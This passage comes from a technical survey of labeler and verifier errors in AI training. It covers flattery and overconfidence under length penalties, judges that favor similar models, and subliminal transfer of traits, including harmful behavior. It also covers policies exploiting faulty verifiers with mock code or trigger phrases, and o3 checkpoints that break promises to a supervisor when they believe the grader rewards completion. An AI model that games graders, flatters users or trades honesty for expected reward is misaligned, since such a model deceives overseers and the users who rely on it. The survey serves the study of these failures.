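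| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence for telling right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the models became more confident and less accurate. Reinforcement learning without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. A standard multiple-choice test showed no drop in accuracy, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the problem.

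Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where removing one unintended way to score well pushes the policy toward another. For example, under a length penalty, dropping hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" reduces the penalty and may also raise the reward model's score, because reward models tend to favor confident answers.

That could explain the rise in confidence, but the penalty may have reduced accuracy more directly, because shorter answers leave less room to work through a question. The experiment shows that the penalty had harmful side effects, but it does not fully separate these two explanations.

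A length penalty could also favor flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after accounting for the model and the prompt. However, the researchers found no significant increase in flattery in their training experiment.

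A fixed set of test answers cannot show whether a penalty has removed a bias or replaced it with another. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by keeping the reward model, the penalty and the test answers the same and changing only the starting policy. Depending on that policy, training can produce a real improvement, an improvement with a new bias, a harmful substitution or only a loss of quality. The test result is the same in all four cases because the test doesn't include the policy's new answers. They also reviewed 30 published attempts to remove such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias was gone without side effects.

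### Judges that resemble the models they judge

A judge's errors can depend on who wrote an answer as well as on its length. Earlier studies found that language models tend to rate their own answers above those of other models, so public rankings that use an AI judge often exclude the judge's own answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this exclusion isn't enough, because judges also favor other models whose mistakes resemble the judge's.

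The researchers measured similarity with a version of kappa called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. On multiple-choice questions, p is how often two models would choose the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. The agreement expected by chance, c, depends on how accurate the models are. If q₁ and q₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option and each question has k options, then

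c = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)/(k − 1)

CAPA = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Two models that each assign 60% probability to the correct option on four-option questions would agree about 41% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 70% of the time, CAPA is 0.49. Unlike an earlier measure of shared errors, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-form answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because more accurate models also resemble capable judges more closely. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was significant for every judge.

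For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B did better, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge. If it would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it will probably mark that answer correct. Its false-positive rate ρ+(x) is then highest on the mistakes the two models share. A policy trained by a judge similar to itself may get no signal to correct those mistakes.

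### Learning from a similar or a different model

Goel and colleagues also studied the similarity between two models when one trains the other. They repeated the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, using the loss that rewards a student for confidence in its own answers. Students gained more when they were initially less similar to their labelers. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after they accounted for the accuracy gap between the two models.

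| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Labeler | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the labeler's answers | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 86.3% |

The student could have improved because the labels brought out knowledge it already had, or because it learned something new from the labeler. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared the labeler with a student trained on correct answers and looked at the test questions that only one of them got right. On questions that only that student got right, the student trained on the labeler's answers was right 71.9% of the time, apparently because it relied on its own knowledge and ignored the labeler's errors. On questions that only the labeler got right, the student trained on its answers was right 42.2% of the time, so it had also learned some new things from the labeler.

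The student did about equally well on the training questions in both cases, but on new questions it relied more often on what it knew before training when the labeler was very similar to it. A student has fewer chances to learn something new from such a labeler, and it probably already has the features it needs to copy the labeler's errors.

Labelers that make different mistakes may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. If the trend continues, adding judges from other companies will give less protection against shared errors.

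The study shows only correlations, and the researchers had no way to make a model less similar to another without also affecting its abilities. They also measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, while judges in training usually compare longer answers.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher model can also pass on a trait through data with no detectable errors. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the output to keep only numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned a student on the lists. The student was the same model as the teacher, without the instruction.

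The student named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before training on the numbers and more than 60% of the time afterward. The effect also appeared with other animals and with data made of computer code or written reasoning. In a more worrying test, the teacher had learned harmful behavior from insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but students trained on the remaining numbers still sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions.

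The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that passing on the trait depended on a match between the two networks' weights, rather than on a hidden meaning in the numbers that any model could learn.

Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical explanation. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then shift slightly as it acquires a trait. That shift slightly changes its outputs on nearly every input, including lists of numbers. Training the student to match those outputs tends to move its weights in the same direction as the teacher's, so the student acquires some of the trait even though the training examples are unrelated to it. The proof covers a single small training step, so it supports this explanation but does not predict how strong the effect will be in a full training run.

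Each list of numbers from the owl-loving teacher is an acceptable answer to its prompt. The intended target and the recorded label therefore agree on every example, so ρ+ and ρ− are both zero, and checking the labels one by one would find no errors. The labeling errors discussed so far, by contrast, can be detected. If a program labels an enlarged heart as normal, a radiologist can see the mistake by looking at the X-ray. If a judge favors long answers, someone can compare its picks with the answers' lengths.

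It is less clear how much this matters for AI judges, because the students in these experiments trained on text that the teacher wrote, which carries much more information than a choice between two answers. But models with shared origins are common in AI feedback. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge was the model that the policy started from. Constitutional AI also begins by training a model on answers that another model revised, which is closer to the setup in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect.

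### How judges differ from report labelers

An AI judge, like a program that labels radiology reports, is cheap and fairly consistent but makes systematic errors. The program labels the heart as normal when a report doesn't mention it, and a judge may rate an answer higher because it is longer.

In reinforcement learning with an AI judge, the policy writes the examples that the judge labels. If the judge overrates one kind of answer, training makes the policy produce more of it. By contrast, CheXpert's errors on one kind of X-ray don't make that kind of X-ray more common in the dataset.

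Suppose 2% of a policy's answers flatter the user, and the reward model scores them three points higher than equally good answers without flattery. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e⁶, or about 400. Flattery then appears in 89% of answers, so a scoring error that affected only 2% of answers when the developers checked the judge now affects most of them.

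New answers can also differ from anything in the reward model's training data. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model stale, because it learned from the starting policy's answers but must score those of a changed policy. They instead had the judge score each new answer directly from 1 to 10 during training, and human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time. Direct scoring lets the judge apply its own knowledge to unfamiliar answers, but the policy also trains directly on any errors the judge makes. In the worst case, performance can collapse while the reward keeps rising.

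## Errors that reinforcement learning can exploit

A verifier's error rate can change during training even if the verifier stays the same, because the policy writes the answers that the verifier marks. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and any answer containing a certain phrase. If 5% of the policy's wrong answers contain the phrase at first, the false-positive rate ρ+ is 0.05 and J is 0.95. If the policy learns to put the phrase in every answer, ρ+ rises to 1 and J falls to 0.

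### One round of training

Developers often train a policy against a verifier with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). One round has four steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same question.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward, 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
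4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight answers are right and the verifier makes no mistakes, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If the verifier accepts all or none of the eight answers, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

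When a verifier's errors are random, the average reward is 1 − ρ− for a right answer and ρ+ for a wrong one. The difference is J. For example, if the verifier rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, the average rewards are 0.7 and 0.2, so J is 0.5, compared with 1 for a verifier that makes no errors. Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't change this difference, and dividing by the standard deviation σ makes it J/σ.

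Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this result to calculate how the share of wrong answers to a question, p, changes during training. In their simplest model,

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction:

- If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer and accuracy rises toward 100%.
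- If J is zero, training has no direction, and accuracy drifts only through the luck of which answers the policy happens to write.
- If J is below zero, wrong answers take over and accuracy collapses.

The formula also gives a rate of zero when p is 1. If a policy never writes a right answer, training has nothing to reinforce, even with a perfect verifier.

Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5. This is a smaller increase than under the earlier rule of thumb, by which halving J quadruples the number of examples a learner needs. The formula describes only the average movement and leaves out the chance variation in small groups of answers, so it may underestimate the number of extra steps.

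### Learning, drift and collapse

To test these predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems and flipped the verifier's marks at random. The table shows the percentage of new problems the model solved on its first try, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

| J | ρ+ | ρ− | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
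| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. But the theory also predicts that every run with J above zero will eventually reach the same accuracy, and the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps. The runs also omitted the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The theory predicts that with this penalty, training would settle at a level that depends on J, so random errors would lower the final accuracy however long training lasted.

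The collapse at J = −0.1 is steep for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer answers, some of which exceed the length limit. The training software gives those answers no reward even if they are right, which would push J further down.

J does not predict every result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, including one that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. J is zero for such rewards, yet the model's score on a standard set of math problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse. A detail of the training algorithm may have amplified useful behaviors the model already had. The model may also have seen the test problems before, since it could complete more than half of them when given the first 60%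 of their text. In another study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, even though J was still positive at 0.4.

### Planting errors in a correct verifier

Random flips give a policy nothing to exploit, because every kind of answer is equally likely to be marked incorrectly. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors that depend on what the policy writes. They used sums of decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can mark these perfectly. They then added one error at a time to the correct verifier and tracked both reward and true accuracy.

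Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B were each trained for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers to each question. The table shows accuracy on 500 further questions.

| What the verifier got wrong | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
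| Rejected right answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted numbers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random verifier errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo was still well behind after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half of its right answers at random. Systematic false negatives had little effect on final accuracy because the policy could learn to avoid them. For example, when the verifier rejected right answers that contained a certain formula marker, the policy stopped using the marker and then learned arithmetic normally.

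In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer in English. J was close to zero at the start, since almost no right answer passed. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that kept the language detector from classifying its answers as English. Both then improved at arithmetic, so the error changed how they wrote but didn't stop them from learning the task. A policy can't avoid an error by writing differently if the error depends on the question. If a verifier rejects every answer to geometry questions, for example, the policy gets no useful signal about geometry.

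Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the verifier accepted numbers close to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. It then accepted almost every answer, so almost every advantage was zero and accuracy stopped rising. Egashira and colleagues call this a plateau, and use "collapse" for cases where accuracy falls during training, as it did with "python".

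The same pattern appeared in repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

### Why "python" did more harm than "Certainly"

The two rules each accept any answer containing one particular word, but the models learned a way of answering along with the word. Models rewarded for "Certainly" began their answers with it and then worked through the sum, usually correctly. Models rewarded for "python" wrote mock code. In one example, the model wrote the sum as a Python program, added a block that looked like the program's output, and gave an answer of about −33.05, when the correct answer was 79.637. The code never ran, and the number in the output block was arbitrary.

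Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. For a pattern t, such as a word or phrase,

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain t

where A*(y) is the advantage that a correct verifier would give the answer. Suppose the policy gets half of its answers to each question right, so that right answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. If 70% of the answers containing a phrase are right, the phrase's conditional advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If only 10% are right, it is −0.8. A positive value means that answers with the phrase tend to be better than the policy's other answers.

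If a verifier accepts every answer that contains a particular phrase, reinforcement learning makes such answers more common. If those answers are usually right, accuracy can still rise until nearly every answer contains the phrase, and then it stalls. If they are usually wrong, the policy moves toward a behavior that fails. Training favors mock code, which always earns the reward, over honest but wrong attempts at the sum, which earn nothing.

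The researchers then tried 51 short phrases as triggers, with one training run for each. They chose phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's answers. These four show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
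| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

"Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage as "reason step by", but it was rarer and did almost no harm, disappearing as the policy learned to answer correctly without it. "Reason step by" spread before that could happen, and the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over instead of answering. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage could spread even from a low starting share, because they were reinforced along with the correct answers that contained them.

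Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on the policy as well as the verifier. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the other two models had no effect on it. But with "Certainly", it plateaued much lower than they did. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it could already write many correct answers without the word, so rewarding the word did little to reward correctness.

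Errors can also interact. The researchers combined the rule that accepts "Certainly" with the one that rejects English. Qwen again switched to Chinese, where "Certainly" doesn't come up, and its training was only delayed, but OLMo collapsed completely.

Accuracy on a single try can understate how much ability a model has kept. With 16 tries per question, the Qwen model trained on "Certainly" solved 90.0% of questions at least once, close to the 91.0% solved by the model trained with a correct verifier. It could still find the answers, but training no longer favored them. The model trained on "python" solved only 4.0%, down from 86.2% before training. Egashira and colleagues measured only outputs, so we don't know whether that model's activations still contained the right sums.

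### A lower error rate with a worse result

The verifier that accepted nearby numbers accepted them on both sides of the right answer. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting them on only one side, for instance numbers slightly too high. This halved the accepted range, so the verifier produced fewer false positives at the start and J was higher, but final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo.

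The researchers suggest that the one-sided error taught the models to overestimate or underestimate. When errors in both directions earn the reward, training favors neither direction, and an estimate aimed at the correct number is most likely to fall within the accepted range. Aiming too high becomes safer when only errors on the high side are rewarded. A developer who compared the two verifiers by error rate or J before training would have picked the worse one.

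A trigger that works only some of the time is much less dangerous. When answers containing "python" passed 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first and then recovered. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the error and learned almost normally, probably because a right answer always received the reward, while mock code received it only half the time.

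The researchers also tried using the correct verifier in one step out of ten, which was enough to lift most of the plateaus. With "python", training still collapsed at that rate, and preventing this required correct marking in every second step. The trigger usually remained, because the models learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the policy learned only from the steps with correct marking.

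These errors are simpler than most real ones, and the researchers tested them only on arithmetic. But Gupta and Joshi describe several cases in which policies trained with faulty AI judges learned to give empty answers or stock phrases that the judges wrongly accepted.

### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

The titles of two 2026 papers state opposite conclusions. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, and they reversed the verifier's marks on every answer in randomly chosen groups. When they reversed up to 20% of groups, the model's score late in training was within one point of its score with correct marks, and at 30% it was within about two points. Results varied between runs, so the true loss at 20% could be almost three points.

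Reversing every reward in a group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If that happens with probability q, the average advantage is 1 − 2q times the correct one, which is again J. The errors were also new each time a question came up, so they could cancel out over training. Plesner and colleagues note that their flips do not model a verifier's persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

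*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examines errors in the answer key. Earlier work had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own wrong answers and found that it learned almost as well as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked that answer key and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognize an equivalent expression.

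They removed those problems and trained on the remaining 12,769, all with wrong answer keys. Accuracy was 8 to 10 points lower than after training on correct keys, and no better than when they rewarded the model only for presenting its answer in the requested format. Accuracy fell less when a smaller share of the keys was wrong, dropping 1.5 points when 10% were wrong.

Gupta and Joshi resolve the conflict by distinguishing random errors from consistent ones. Random flips average out, but a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up. These keys also came from the model's own mistakes, so the policy could easily produce the rewarded answers.

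The formula from Rad and colleagues would predict a collapse here, since J is negative for a question whose key accepts a wrong answer and rejects every right one. One likely reason it didn't happen is that the test questions were new. A wrong answer to one problem doesn't help with another, and the policy still had to work through the problem to reach the kind of mistake in the key. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as keys, which mostly reward lucky guesses, accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below the untrained model's.

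Real errors in answer keys also made trained models less accurate. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries, found mistakes in 62% of them, and corrected those. Five models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected set.

Overall, the survey concludes that the kind of damage an error does depends on its structure, and the amount depends on its rate. But the evidence comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics.

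### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

False positives in real tests are not always exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An incorrect program can pass all of them, and if it does, it will pass every time. An extended version has about 105 tests per task.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of these tasks, using the original tests in five runs and the additional tests in another five. Each run lasted 400 steps, and everything else was kept the same. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On new tasks, scored with the additional tests, the two groups of runs differed by only 0.20 points. A developer who watched only the training reward would have overestimated the model's ability, but the false positives barely affected what it learned.

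Some of the extra reward went to correct programs, because the additional tests also contain mistakes. Zhang checked all 2,821 answers that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones, and found that about 48% were definitely wrong.

The policy did not appear to be learning to exploit the tests. The share of false positives was already at its long-run level in the first training steps. The untrained model wrote the same wrong programs. The largest group of false positives consisted of 55 different programs that showed no sign of a shared trick.

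That last finding may explain the difference from the arithmetic experiments. There, using the word "python" earned a reward on every question, so each reward made the model more likely to use it on all of them. A weak test accepts particular wrong programs for one task, and learning to write them doesn't help with the next task. However, Zhang tested only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on short tasks. A larger model with longer training might discover a flaw that many weak tests share, such as never checking unusual inputs.

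### A medical answer key partly written by AI

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark that asks language models to calculate medical scores from patient notes. Its creators produced the answer key largely by machine. GPT-3.5 matched notes to suitable questions, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each note, and scripts calculated a score from those facts.

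Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each score five times without seeing the original key, and made a new key from the answers on which at least four attempts agreed. They estimate that at least 27% of the original test answers are wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases and agreed with the new key on 74% and the original on 20%. Both figures cover only disputed cases, so the original key's overall accuracy is much higher than 20%.

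The researchers then trained the same model by reinforcement learning with each key. On cases that physicians had answered, the model trained on the new key was 13.5 points more accurate than the one trained on the original. Part of this gain may come from cases with missing information, where the answer in the new key can be "not enough information". The original key always gives a score, even when the notes don't support one.

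The policy can't trigger these errors, because the key for each patient is fixed before training and no choice of words makes a wrong score match it. But the policy may still learn some of them. If the script for one calculator uses the wrong scoring rule, the key will be wrong in the same way for many patients, and a policy can earn more reward by learning the script's rule. That would be an imitable error, like those of the image models trained on report labels. Ye and colleagues list faulty scripts among the possible sources of error, but comparing the two keys doesn't show how much of the damage came from rules the model learned and how much from inconsistent rewards.

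### Whether models learn to predict the grader

A policy that writes mock code has learned to exploit one error, but a policy that could predict what its grader will accept might exploit any error it detected. This second policy would resemble the human simulator in the earlier example of the guarded diamond, which reports what a person watching the video would answer instead of what happened.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this tendency reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. During ordinary training, a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers want can behave identically, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. To separate the two, the researchers changed the beliefs:

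1. They took two copies of the same model.
2. They fine-tuned one copy on synthetic documents stating that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The documents for the other copy stated the reverse.
3. They gave both copies a task in which the model could succeed only by breaking a promise to its supervisor, and compared how often each did so.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might not believe the statement or might recognize the prompt as a test.

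The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 points. The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it trained on any documents, so the documents about task completion did not make it less honest. The documents about honesty made it keep its promise, which suggests its honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

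The researchers found a similar trend in 14 coding tests of harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions of the model sided more often with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the effect changed much less during training. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to the documents in general. The strength of the trend varied between tests.

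The researchers also compared gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The documents shifted the original model's behavior toward the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86 points. Training a model to exploit a faulty grader can thus make it more responsive to graders in other situations.

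The o3 results don't show that grader errors caused the change. Even an error-free grader would reward a policy for predicting its marks, so correcting a verifier's errors might not prevent reward-seeking. The experiment also measures behavior and doesn't identify a representation of the grader in the model's activations. o3's written reasoning gives some further evidence. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of cases. In one selected example, a user asked for an odd number, but the model gave an even one because accompanying data indicated that the grader would reward it.

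### Which traits spread during training

Conditional advantage relates one phrase to the correct reward, but the same idea can apply to any trait, including a pattern in a model's activations. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked 15 sparse autoencoder features during a model's training on school math problems. Training changed only the layers after the one where the features were measured, so the features' response to a given text could not change. If a feature became more active on average, the model must have been writing different text.

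Whether a feature became more or less active over 20 training steps was associated with its initial correlation with reward, though the size of the change varied between features. The researchers rewarded correct answers and did not try to interpret the features. The result supports the idea that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever accompanies reward, but it does not show that a model learns to represent its grader.

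Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a general framework of this kind, Trait Selection Decomposition. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues designed it to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tested it on several training setups.

*Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy mathematical model, reward-seeking can dominate even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is varied enough. This is plausible because an exploit like the "python" trigger succeeds with only one verifier and becomes less useful as training adds others, while predicting what each grader will accept succeeds with all of them. Both works concern which traits spread during training, and a model could seek reward without a single, identifiable feature for its grader.

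## Finding and correcting systematic labeler error

Developers usually test a model on examples they set aside before training. If the same labeler produced the test labels, a model can score well by repeating the labeler's errors, as in the intensive-care example. By contrast, random errors in test labels make even a perfect model appear to make mistakes.

### How a test can favor the wrong model

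Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are ill. The labeler marks all 100 as ill, along with 198 (2%) of the 9,900 healthy patients, so the test counts 298 patients as ill.

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that a model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it leaves unflagged. If a labeler marks 298 patients as ill but 198 of them are healthy, a model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 90 of the 100 who are ill. If its mistakes are independent of the labeler's, it also flags 5% of the 198 healthy patients, or about 10. It therefore flags about 100 of the 298, so its sensitivity measured against the labeler's labels is only 34%.

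| Model | Ill patients flagged (of 100) | Wrongly labeled patients flagged (of 198) | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 34% |
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity, unrelated mistakes | 90 | 10 | 34% |
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity, repeats the labeler's mistakes | 90 | 198 | 97% |

The last two models are equally accurate. Each flags 495 healthy patients, but those flagged by the model in the last row include everyone the labeler got wrong. That model's measured sensitivity is far higher than the perfect model's. Measured sensitivity also can't distinguish the perfect model from one that misses a tenth of the ill patients.

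*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated this problem for language models that label radiology reports. When 10% of patients were ill and the labeler marked 10% of healthy patients as ill, a perfect model's measured sensitivity was about 53%. (The preprint's abstract gives the labeler's error rate as 5%, but a 5% rate would give a sensitivity of 69%.) When 90% of patients were ill, specificity became the more vulnerable measure, and a labeler that missed 10% of the ill patients reduced a perfect model's measured specificity to about 53%.

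The simulation also shows how much a model's measured sensitivity depends on the mistakes it shares with the labeler. In one case, 10% of patients were ill, the labeler had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the model had 95% for both. Measured against the labeler's labels, the model's sensitivity could be anywhere from 63%, with the least overlap in mistakes, to 100%, with the most. If the mistakes were independent, it would be about 65%.

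The newsletter AI-Rx, describing research in the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a 2% labeling error can halve measured sensitivity. By the same arithmetic, a perfect model's measured sensitivity falls to half when about 2% of patients are ill, and to a third when 1% are, as in the example above.

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, found the same effect in trained models. They used 1,827 tweets in which both experts and crowd workers had labeled each word's part of speech. They replaced up to 20% of the labels with wrong ones and trained a language model on each version. When the wrong labels were random, accuracy against the correct labels stayed high. When they were the crowd workers' more systematic mistakes, that accuracy fell steadily as the mistakes increased, while the score on test labels with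 the same kind of mistakes appeared to rise.

*Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning* (2023) describes a similar risk with dental X-rays. The researchers made the boxes marking hardened plaque consistently too large or too small, and concluded that testing a model on faulty labels may hide the effects of training it on them.

### Checking a random sample

Experts can label a random sample of examples without seeing the recorded labels. Comparing the two sets of labels can reveal errors nobody suspected, but a sample small enough for experts to label contains few instances of a rare error.

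Suppose a systematic error occurs only in one group that makes up 2% of the data. If experts check 500 random examples, about 10 will come from that group, though the number could easily be 4 or 16 by chance. If the labeler also makes random errors on 5% of the other examples, the experts will find about 25 of those, and the few errors with a common cause may not stand out.

Ten cases are also too few to estimate the error rate within the group precisely. If the labeler is wrong on seven of them, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A perfect learner copies an error on clear cases if the labeler makes it on more than half of them, so the sample can't show whether the model will learn this one. If the true rate is 30%, the experts should expect to find three such errors in the whole sample, with a 5% chance of finding none.

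A developer who already suspects errors in the group can sample from it directly. Checking 100 of its members gives as much information about the group as 5,000 random checks.

In reinforcement learning, checks on the starting policy's answers may also miss errors that matter later in training, when the policy is stronger. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without an answer key that rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

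### Why agreement is weak evidence

A cheaper plan is to run two labelers and have experts check only the examples on which the labelers disagree. This finds many errors per check but misses every error the labelers share.

| Errors | Labelers agree | Share of agreed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 82% | 1.2% |
| Mostly shared (both wrong on 8%) | 96% | 8.3% |

The labelers with shared errors agree more often, but the labels they agree on are much less accurate. If experts settle every disagreement correctly, 8% of all labels will still be wrong, compared with 1% when the errors are unrelated.

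Adding more labelers may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges carried only about two effective votes, meaning that their combined verdict was worth about as much as that of two independent judges. One common formula for n votes whose errors have an average correlation of r is:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

By this formula, nine votes count as two independent votes when r is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 2.3.

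Developers can try to account for shared errors when they combine the votes. In one study the survey covers, such a method beat majority voting on most benchmarks. In another, it closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual judges and independent ones. Neither study tested the method in reinforcement learning.

People can share errors too. For example, they tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. When 25% were cancerous, voting reduced misses, as it usually does.

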